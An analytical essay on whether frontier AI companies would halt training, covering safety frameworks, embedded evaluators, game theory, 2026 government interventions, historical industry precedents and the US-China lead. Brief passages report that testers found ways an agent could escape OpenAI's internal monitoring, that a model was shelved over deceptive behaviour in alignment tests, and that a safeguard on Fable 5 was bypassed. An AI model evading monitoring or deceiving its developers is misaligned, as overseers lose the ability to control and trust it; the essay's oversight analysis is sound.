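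In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some precautions do society little good unless everyone takes them.

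The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. Anthropic might lower its protections if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did, it would say so publicly and press the US government to regulate.

The argument about added risk is reasonable for any one company, but it works badly when several use it. Suppose four developers have strong safeguards and one drops them. Each of the other three can argue that relaxing its own safeguards would add little risk, and once a second company does so, the remaining two can make that argument more strongly. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival would limit how far OpenAI relaxed its safeguards, but it wouldn't constrain the other companies.

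These clauses, which let a company loosen its safeguards, are also easier to trigger than a promise to pause if rivals stop. A company can see that a rival has released a dangerous model, because the model is on sale, but without inspectors it can't tell whether a rival has stopped training.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Its rewritten policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. According to *Time*, Anthropic promised instead to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

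This is a company policy of doing what Carlsmith calls "burning a lead." It requires nothing of a company that is behind, and it may require nothing of any company when the race is close. In mid-November, Epoch AI reported that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied. If both companies had such a rule, each could reasonably have concluded that it wasn't the leader.

Some promises to stop don't mention rivals. OpenAI pledged in its framework that if a model reached the "critical" level of risk, the company would pause development until it had better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face breach might have reached that level. OpenAI did not confirm this, but it deactivated the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that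 AI could not be built safely. In both cases, the company itself judges whether the condition has been met.

### How embedded evaluators would supply proof

Anthropic began embedding evaluators in October. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. It was also working with SecureBio, another nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture.

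Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

Anthropic chooses the evaluators. Its stated criteria include expertise and independence, and evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. These criteria may satisfy the public, but a competitor deciding whether to stop its own training would probably want a say in who inspects its rivals. A single evaluator working at every developer would at least apply the same standards to all of them.

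METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Dmytro Syzov (2026), reporting for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, writes that Anthropic may require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the removed information.

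The first results came out on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI that automates research. The arrangement therefore produced at least one finding that a company would be unlikely to volunteer about itself.

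METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company trying to prove that it had paused would have to convince those same developers.

This may matter less for a pause than for a general assessment of risk. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, such as "Anthropic has started no training run above the limit since January," which would reveal very little about how Anthropic trains its models. A rival would have to trust METR, and METR would have to know about all the computing power Anthropic uses, including any it rents. Six people with good access might be able to verify a halt on large runs, but they would have a much harder time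 verifying one that also covered small experiments.

An evaluator who discovers a violation also needs someone to act on it. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, arguing that supervisors have an effect only when serious government penalties back them. METR can publish its findings, which might be enough to end a pause, since the other companies would learn that a rival had cheated, but it can't make the rival stop. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would partly meet this objection. As Parekh summarizes it, the government or licensed testers could block both the release of a model and its training.

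OpenAI had promised to match Anthropic on evaluators. In October, METR reported on a three-week test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, ran the test with deep access and found several ways an agent could escape monitoring. They also found that when the test began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by attempting tasks. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to those runs for its most capable models. The test was useful, but competitors can't use a three-week inspection of one system to verify what OpenAI trains afterward.

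### What a promise to stop is worth

Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and it binds nobody. Most of the statements above are close to cheap talk. A listener can learn something from such a message only if someone with different plans would not have sent it.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a company that plans to race gets 4 if its rival stops and 2 if the rival races. It therefore wants the rival to stop and has every reason to promise that it will stop too. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that the assurance game has the same problem. A company that prefers mutual restraint but plans to race because it fears its rival will still gets 3 if the rival stops and only 2 if it doesn't, so it would make the same promise.

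So when Altman or Amodei endorses a joint slowdown, a rival can't tell from the words alone which game the other company is playing, or whether it will keep its word. But talk can still help companies that would all like to stop. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested Aumann's argument in the laboratory and found that pairs mostly reached the better outcome if one player announced a choice before making it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who believes the announcement only has more reason to cheat.

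Nothing the companies have done since September has tested the central promise, because no frontier developer has verifiably stopped and waited for the others to follow. Their unilateral actions are still informative because they gave something up to take them.

### September to December 2026

OpenAI was the first to hold back a model. Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI did this without asking its rivals to do the same, so competition evidently doesn't force a developer to release everything it builds. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve the model, because customers don't want a deceptive one, and it released GPT-6.2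 Astra in November, the month after GPT-6.1 Astra was due.

The day after that report, the main American developers signed the White House accord, the closest thing they have to a joint standard. Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Google and Anthropic pressed ahead. On October 28, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, open only to selected users, took first place in the ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Gemini 4 Neon, Google's fourth model in seven weeks, followed on November 18. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, five points above the previous record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the gain equaled roughly four months of progress at that rate.

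These releases are weaker evidence of bad faith than they look. Developers probably did much of the work on them before Amodei's essay, and a company can slow its next model while selling the current one. A company's decisions about what to train next are better evidence of its intentions.

Anthropic announced several such decisions on November 30. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic would delay it further if its security and safety work weren't far enough along by January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the software that detects misuse. Parekh adds that the company was moving more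 than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens it had already moved.

A six-week delay is significant in a race this close, at about a third of a four-month lead. Anthropic accepted it without any assurance that OpenAI or Google would wait as well. But the timing made it easier, because the company had released a record-setting model three weeks earlier and had gone public that month. Karpf had complained in September that Amodei's worries weren't enough to delay the share offering. Investors don't seem to have minded the slowdown much, as Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

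Amodei has long argued that safer practices spread because good recruits favor companies that adopt them and competitors then copy them. Altman's quick promise about evaluators partly supports this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a safety-minded company that races to stay in front draws others into racing, and that it could set an example from second place.

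Anthropic's smallest measure applies for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Anthropic calls this an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate and asks what it would achieve if AI needed six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, whereas Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down might buy "an extra year or two".

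Even 84 days overstates the loss, because research continues during each wait. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At that rate, researchers who worked without any AI for 14 days would get about a week's worth of AI-assisted work done, and so lose about a week. They would lose less than that in practice, because they can keep using the previous model. The loss from each wait would approach 14 days only if new models came to do nearly all of the research.

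Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic adopted for itself. Over six generations, the recommended wait would add up to 12 to 18 months. The difference between the two waits is the closest thing in the public record to a measurement of how much longer Anthropic would wait if its rivals had to wait too. The Straits Times attributed the shorter wait to pressure to keep pace with rivals and satisfy investors. But the recommendation is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do, because Congress hasn't passed the law and only the 14-day wait has required any sacrifice from the company so far.

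## What does experience show about stopping one company and stopping all?

In June 2026, the US government twice held back a single developer's newest model, Anthropic's by order and OpenAI's by request. These are the closest real cases to an order stopping only one company, but they restricted who could use a finished model and left both companies free to keep training.

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The order stated that this part did not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

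### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

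The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that this was the first time the department had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

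The legal basis was doubtful. Bloomberg obtained and published the letter, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal authorities the letter cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, though the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology. It is unclear whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, because the user never receives the model's weights or code. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, since some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology.

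Anthropic apparently never tested these doubts in court, although it was already suing over a Pentagon decision to blacklist it. Another company, Legion Legaltech, challenged the order on June 23. Anthropic's public response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), called the order a misunderstanding and said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found the technique, which got the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.

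Part of the objection was to unequal treatment. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities.

The two sides settled within three weeks. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, about 19 days after it disappeared. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised the government earlier access to future models and asked for strong regulation "applied equally across frontier model developers".

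David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that before issuing the order, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. If this is right, Anthropic declined to stop alone voluntarily but did so within hours of being ordered to. The refusal is consistent with conditional compliance, but equally consistent with Anthropic's stated view that the flaw was trivial. Its quick obedience is easier to explain, because a willful violation of the export control statute can bring up to 20 years in prison, and every customer would have noticed if Fable 5 had stayed online. In terms of the earlier two-company example, the expected penalty was so high that rivals' actions hardly mattered.

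### The request to OpenAI

About two weeks after the Anthropic order, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed. On June 26 it opened the model to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

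This request had no legal force, so OpenAI had no order to challenge. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary and linked it to the framework that agencies were still designing. The company also wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default". The Information reported that Altman told staff that agreeing was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

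OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, after 13 days of limited access and further government testing. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light (*Scoop*, 2026), but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted". Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, called the result an informal licensing regime without consistent rules.

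Any of three things could explain why OpenAI accepted a request that Anthropic had reportedly refused. OpenAI had less to lose than usual because its main rival was also restricted, with Fable 5 offline when OpenAI made the decision. It had also just watched the government punish Anthropic after the reported refusal. And delaying a launch is easier than withdrawing a product that people already use.

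### What rivals gained in 19 days

The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, a service that software developers use to send requests to models from many companies. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, calculated each company's weekly share of the text that users sent through OpenRouter. The order came on June 12, in the middle of the second week.

| Week | Anthropic | Z.ai | DeepSeek | OpenAI | Google |
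|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2–8 | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 3.4% | 10.5% |
| June 9–15 | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 2.9% | 8.7% |
| June 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| June 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 4.5% | 7.3% |

Anthropic's share of traffic fell about three percentage points from its peak, and the article concludes that most of those points went to Z.ai. Anthropic's American rivals gained almost nothing. OpenAI and Google together had 11.6% of the traffic in the week of the order and 11.8% two weeks later.

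The loss looks smaller when measured from the week before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic's share was 19.1% that week, so it fell by only 1.5 points. Because total traffic was growing quickly, Anthropic's own traffic still rose by roughly a fifth over the month.

Z.ai's gain is hard to attribute to the order. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model at a tenth of Fable 5's price, in the same week that Fable 5 disappeared, so it would probably have gained users without the order. The article also wrongly lists Z.ai's share in early June as zero. In its daily data, an older Z.ai model was handling about 63 billion tokens (fragments of text) a day, nearly 2% of the total.

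Investors thought the order, or at least the new model, helped Z.ai, whose shares rose more than 30% on the Monday after the order (Fortune, 2026). But the damage to Anthropic among business customers was probably slight. Bratton, in *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models*, found the dominance of the company's coding tool "proving hard to shake".

These modest losses are weak evidence of what a company would lose by stopping training for 19 days, let alone six months. Anthropic lost sales of a model it had sold for only three days, and it kept the model, its older products and its freedom to build a successor. The order affected research only by barring foreign employees from the two models. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could have excluded some of the people needed to fix the problem.

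The order was also easy to enforce because releases, unlike training runs, are public. So the episode shows that a frontier developer will obey a selective order if disobedience is obvious and the penalties are severe. An order to stop training would also carry severe penalties, but disobedience wouldn't be obvious unless inspectors were already inside the company.

### Cigarette makers asked to stop together

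In 1969, American cigarette companies offered to give up television and radio commercials, their main form of advertising, provided that they all did so at once. That July, Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that the commercials would end by September 1970. The companies wanted Congress to exempt the agreement from antitrust law. Congress instead banned the commercials for every company, starting on January 2, 1971.

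The cigarette companies had two reasons to want to leave television together. Commercials largely moved smokers from one brand to another, so a company that quit by itself would have lost customers to those that stayed. And since 1967, federal regulators had required stations that ran cigarette commercials to give free airtime to antismoking messages, a requirement that would have continued to apply unless all the companies left.

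The ban on TV cigarette advertising appears to have helped the tobacco companies. Mitchell and Mulherin (1988), in *Finessing the Political System*, studied tobacco share prices around the ban and found that shareholders earned more than movements in the wider market would predict. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, found that after the ban market shares became more stable, the biggest companies' combined share stopped its long decline, and profit margins rose. Neither study had a similar cigarette industry without a ban for comparison, so other changes in the early 1970s could explain part of these results. But the two studies used different kinds of evidence, and both suggest that the companies benefited.

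The health benefits are much less clear. Annual cigarette consumption per American adult fell from about 4,280 in 1967 to about 3,990 in 1970, while the antismoking messages were on the air, but was back to about 4,150 by 1973. The companies also moved money into magazines, billboards and promotions. Their total spending on advertising and promotion was $361 million in 1970, $252 million in 1971 and $491 million in 1975, according to the Federal Trade Commission.

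The cigarette case is the best historical example of competitors who wanted a rule for all and would not act alone, and it involved about as many large companies as there are frontier developers. To the extent that developers pay for training runs just to keep up with one another, as cigarette companies did with commercials, a common halt would save each of them hundreds of millions of dollars and leave their ranking unchanged. But a better model also attracts new customers and supports higher prices, and developers have borrowed and raised money on the expectation that their models will keep improving. A halt to training could therefore cost the AI industry most of its expected growth, whereas the cigarette industry lost very little by giving up commercials.

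The companies obeyed the ban but shifted their spending to compete where it didn't apply, which should also worry anyone drafting a halt. Frontier developers could do the same through the gaps described earlier, such as small experiments.

### Responsible Care, a promise without penalties

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's main trade association responded with a program called Responsible Care, which it made a condition of membership in 1989. Members promised to follow common codes on pollution, safety and emergency planning. In its early years the program had no outside audits, and the association did not expel members that ignored the codes.

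King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, worked. They tracked the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government, covering about 3,600 plants and some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more for their size were more likely to be members. After the program began, members did not improve faster than nonmembers and seem to have improved more slowly.

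Dirtier companies were more likely to join, so a simple comparison of members with non-members could mislead. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this and found a worse result. Plants whose owners took part raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to statistically similar plants whose owners did not.

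The same researchers found nearly the opposite for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimates that the program cut the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by more than two-thirds. A plausible reason is that companies facing no threat of punishment kept the promises that were already in their interest. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, while a bit of extra pollution mostly harms the neighbors and attracts little attention.

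Secret training is more like the pollution than the accidents, since it benefits the company that does it and spreads the danger to everyone else. The White House accord of September 2026 has the same weakness as early Responsible Care, because a signatory that ignores it faces no penalty. A handful of AI developers might police one another better than nearly two hundred chemical companies could, because OpenAI or Google would attract attention whatever it did, while a small chemical company could hide behind the industry's collective reputation. But the AI companies also have far more to gain from cheating, since one that trained in secret might hope to overtake the whole industry, while a chemical company that skimped on filters only saved some money.

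### How much does it help to know that others are complying?

For *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) surveyed 233 American companies to find out whether a heavy penalty against one polluter changes how others in its industry behave. For each industry they chose a prominent case and asked whether companies had heard of it. Only 42% could identify that case, but 89% could name some enforcement action against another company, and 63% said they had taken some step toward compliance after learning of one.

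Fear doesn't seem to have been the main reason. Most of the companies were already obeying the law, and the researchers concluded that news of a penalty mostly reassured them that obeying wasn't foolish. It also reminded them to check that their own procedures worked. This is direct evidence for the reassurance that Levi and Braithwaite describe in taxpayers. But the evidence rests on what companies said about themselves, and companies like to present themselves as law-abiding.

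News of a penalty would reach every frontier developer the same day, so the first half of the mechanism would work better in AI than it did among the firms surveyed. The second half might work worse, because a developer that hears about a rival's secret training run may already have lost its lead, and a fine won't restore it. A metal-plating shop has usually lost little to a competitor by the time it hears about the competitor's fine. Inspectors would have to catch a violation early for the penalty to reassure other developers.

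Laboratory experiments can separate the wish to match others from the fear of losing to them. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. If all four contributed everything, each ended up with 32 tokens, and if nobody contributed, each had 20. A student who kept everything while the other three contributed everything got 44, and a student who alone contributed everything got 8.

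Keeping all 20 tokens therefore earned a student 12 more than contributing them, whatever the others did. A purely selfish player would contribute nothing, even if certain that the others would contribute everything. The experimenters asked each student to fill in a table showing how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of the group. These answers could determine real payments, so the students had a reason to answer seriously.

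Half of the students contributed more when the others did. About 30% never contributed anything. Another 14% increased their contributions up to a point and then reduced them as the others gave still more, much like a company that finds cheating most attractive when its rivals are most restrained. So for many people, knowing that others will cooperate matters even if it doesn't change what they gain by cheating.

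The result is less encouraging for a group that must cooperate without enforcement. If 30% of people are free riders, a random group of four contains at least one about 76% of the time. Most of the conditional cooperators also gave slightly less than the others' average. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (2010), a later study by Fischbacher and Gächter, found that this habit helps explain why cooperation decays in repeated play. If everyone gives 90% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions halve in about seven rounds.

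The students played with strangers for small sums, whereas a chief executive has duties to shareholders and a board that can intervene. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how many companies would match their rivals' restraint. It is better evidence about the individuals inside them, such as researchers deciding whether to support a halt. The decay probably has a counterpart in AI, where a company that suspects its rivals of running slightly larger experiments than the rules allow may start to do the same.

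### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists once voluntarily stopped a promising line of research, and the stop held. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Some worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiments. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer.

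Researchers appear to have complied everywhere, although there was no law or formal penalty. The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, roughly 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to its risk. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health made this approach a binding condition of its grants.

Several features made the stop easier to keep than an AI halt would be. It covered only a few types of experiment, and the planned conference gave everyone reason to expect it to end soon. Most of the researchers worked at universities and relied on public grants, so a biologist who defied the request risked reputation and funding. Scientists also had little to gain from a forbidden experiment they couldn't publish, whereas an AI company can profit from a model it keeps secret.

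The field was barely commercial at the time. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and the resulting patents eventually earned about $255 million in license fees. But few people foresaw such sums in 1974, and Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, was founded only in 1976.

The rules came under more strain once scientific fame and a large market were at stake. By early 1977, several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified for such work. They later destroyed the copies they had made, repeated the experiment with an approved carrier and announced their success that spring. The public learned about the violation only in the fall, from an article in *Science*.

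Berg drew a similar lesson in *Asilomar 1975: DNA Modification Secured* (2008). He advised scientists at publicly funded institutions to agree on rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. Corporate scientists have dominated frontier AI for years, so the moratorium is a poor guide to whether AI developers would stop without an order.

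## How do foreign rivals change the calculation?

Biologists around the world appear to have joined the 1974 research halt, but an order halting American AI companies couldn't bind DeepSeek, Z.ai or any other developer in China.

In the two-company prisoner's dilemma, each American company gets 3 if both stop, 2 if both race and 4 if it races alone. Suppose there is a probability p that a foreign company overtakes them while both are stopped, and that this would reduce each one's payoff by 4. Stopping together is then worth 3 − 4p on average. At p = 25%, that is 2, the same as racing together, so neither company has a reason to prefer the halt. Cheating also becomes more tempting. If a company that kept racing would stay ahead of the foreign company, it gains 1 + 4p by cheating instead of 1. At p = 25%, the expected penalty must exceed 2, as it must under a selective order, so with these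 numbers binding every domestic company at once no longer has an advantage.

That chance depends on how far ahead the American companies are when they stop and how fast the foreign ones advance during the halt.

### How long is the American lead?

A lead is the time a follower will need to catch up. Since nobody can observe that in advance, researchers usually estimate it from past results. They take the best Chinese model's score on a set of tests and count the months since an American model first reached it. In January 2026, Epoch AI did this with its capabilities index and found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. This count equals the lead only if Chinese companies improve from that score to the current American level as fast as American companies did, and they may take longer because they have fewer chips.

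In August, the AI Futures Project estimated China's lag in AI at four to eight months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months in late November. The article attributes the lag to export controls, China's immature chip industry and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one).

Several widely quoted figures measure the gap in scores rather than time. Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6% behind US models in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But in early December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi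 K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth with 47, a score 28% lower.

China did not fall that far behind in two months. Qi Ruifeng (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur who asked why American models had pulled ahead again, points out that Artificial Analysis changed its tests at the end of October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more unpublished questions. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old version.

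Percentage gaps also shrink when tests are easy. If one model answers 97% of questions correctly and another 94%, the gap is about 3%, but the weaker model makes twice as many mistakes. Qi suspects that the new tests, which give more weight to long stretches of independent work, show a gap that the old ones hid. The new tests are probably the better guide for judging a halt, because a follower that can automate research is the most likely to overtake the leader.

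All these figures compare released models, not the stronger ones that American developers use internally. Seven months is a reasonable working estimate of the American lead for late 2026, but the lead could easily be a few months longer or shorter.

### A six-month halt with a seven-month lead

Suppose the American companies are seven months ahead and stop for six months. If the Chinese companies advance independently at their usual pace, they make up six months, and the lead shrinks to one month. But if half of their progress depends on copying American models, and the halt leaves them nothing useful to copy, they make up only three months, and the Americans resume with a lead of four months.

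If the leader halts for H months, its remaining lead is L − sH, where L is its lead at the start and s is the follower's speed during the halt as a fraction of its usual speed. The follower catches up after L/s months, so closing a seven-month lead takes 7 months at full speed and 14 at half speed. The AI Futures Project's estimates imply about half speed, because taking a year to close a lead of four to eight months puts s between one-third and two-thirds.

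| During the six-month halt | Follower gains | Lead left |
|---|---|---|
| The follower advances independently | 6 months | 1 month |
| Half its progress depends on copying, which ends at once | 3 months | 4 months |
| Half its progress depends on copying, which ends after three months | 4.5 months | 2.5 months |
| The follower is independent, but a chip shortage slows it by a third | 4 months | 3 months |
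| The follower steals the leader's best model on the first day, then advances independently | 13 months | None; the follower is 6 months ahead |

The four-month result is optimistic because a halt on training leaves existing American models on sale. A company seven months behind can keep distilling them until it has nearly caught up. To prevent this, American developers would have to detect customers who are collecting answers in bulk, or keep their best models off the market. Qi says they are already trying to limit the spread of their capabilities, so that followers must rely more on their own chips, data and methods. *America First*, a newsletter essay, argues that slowing American companies would probably also slow open models elsewhere and might therefore preserve their lead, though it calls this speculation.

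Chip export controls slow the part of a follower's progress that doesn't depend on copying. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in mass-producing frontier chips, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years. The United States has about seven times China's computing power, by Epoch AI's figures. If each doubling buys the same amount of time, that should be worth roughly 10 to 20 months. The measured lead is shorter, presumably because Chinese companies close part of the gap through efficiency and copying.

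American companies would also still have their advantage in chips after a halt, so they could rebuild part of a lost lead once training resumed. But the chip controls have gaps. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington to crack down on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centers outside China.

Theft does far more damage during a halt than at other times. If a spy copies the weights of the leader's best model, the lead disappears that day. Normally the leader would soon regain it by training better models, but during a halt it can't, while the thief builds on the stolen model. The thief would need enough chips to run the model, but there is a strong case for having tight security in place before a halt begins.

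Publishing weights has a similar effect and is legal. If an American company releases an open-weight model that is two months behind the best, Chinese developers can start from it, and the American lead shrinks from seven months to two. Chinese developers also publish models that other Chinese developers can build on. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. The American companies need to stay ahead of whichever Chinese developer is fastest.

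A follower could even speed up during a halt. Qi thinks recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, may be changing the competition. A Chinese company that reached this stage while the Americans were stopped might move at 1.25 times its usual pace. It would then make seven and a half months of progress in six months, enough to erase the American lead.

### How bad would it be to lose the lead?

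Amodei regards a Chinese refusal to slow down as the hardest dilemma in the plan to pace AI development. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he argues that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would take the risks that American companies were avoiding. Even if nothing went wrong, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He concludes that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead.

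Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei sets a stricter condition and would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China. The argument about the lead doesn't require a global freeze for every pause, because a three-month halt would leave at least four months of a seven-month lead even if China never slowed. Amodei's condition makes more sense for a pause with no fixed end, since one that lasts until researchers solve a safety problem could outlast any lead.

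The Trump administration has put keeping the lead in AI ahead of slowing down. On September 14, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump wrote, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). He also told an audience by telephone that nothing Amodei had said would stop American progress. But the administration's interventions over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June suggest that it accepts some delay to American products when it sees a specific danger.

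Bauschard, who writes on education and AI, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the harm of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A country might lead in solving mathematics problems but trail in robotics, or have the best model for only a month. Drones need factories, minerals, energy and trained crews as well as AI. In Bauschard's view, a lead matters when it lets one side do something the other can't counter, such as launch a cyberattack that the other can neither detect nor recover from.

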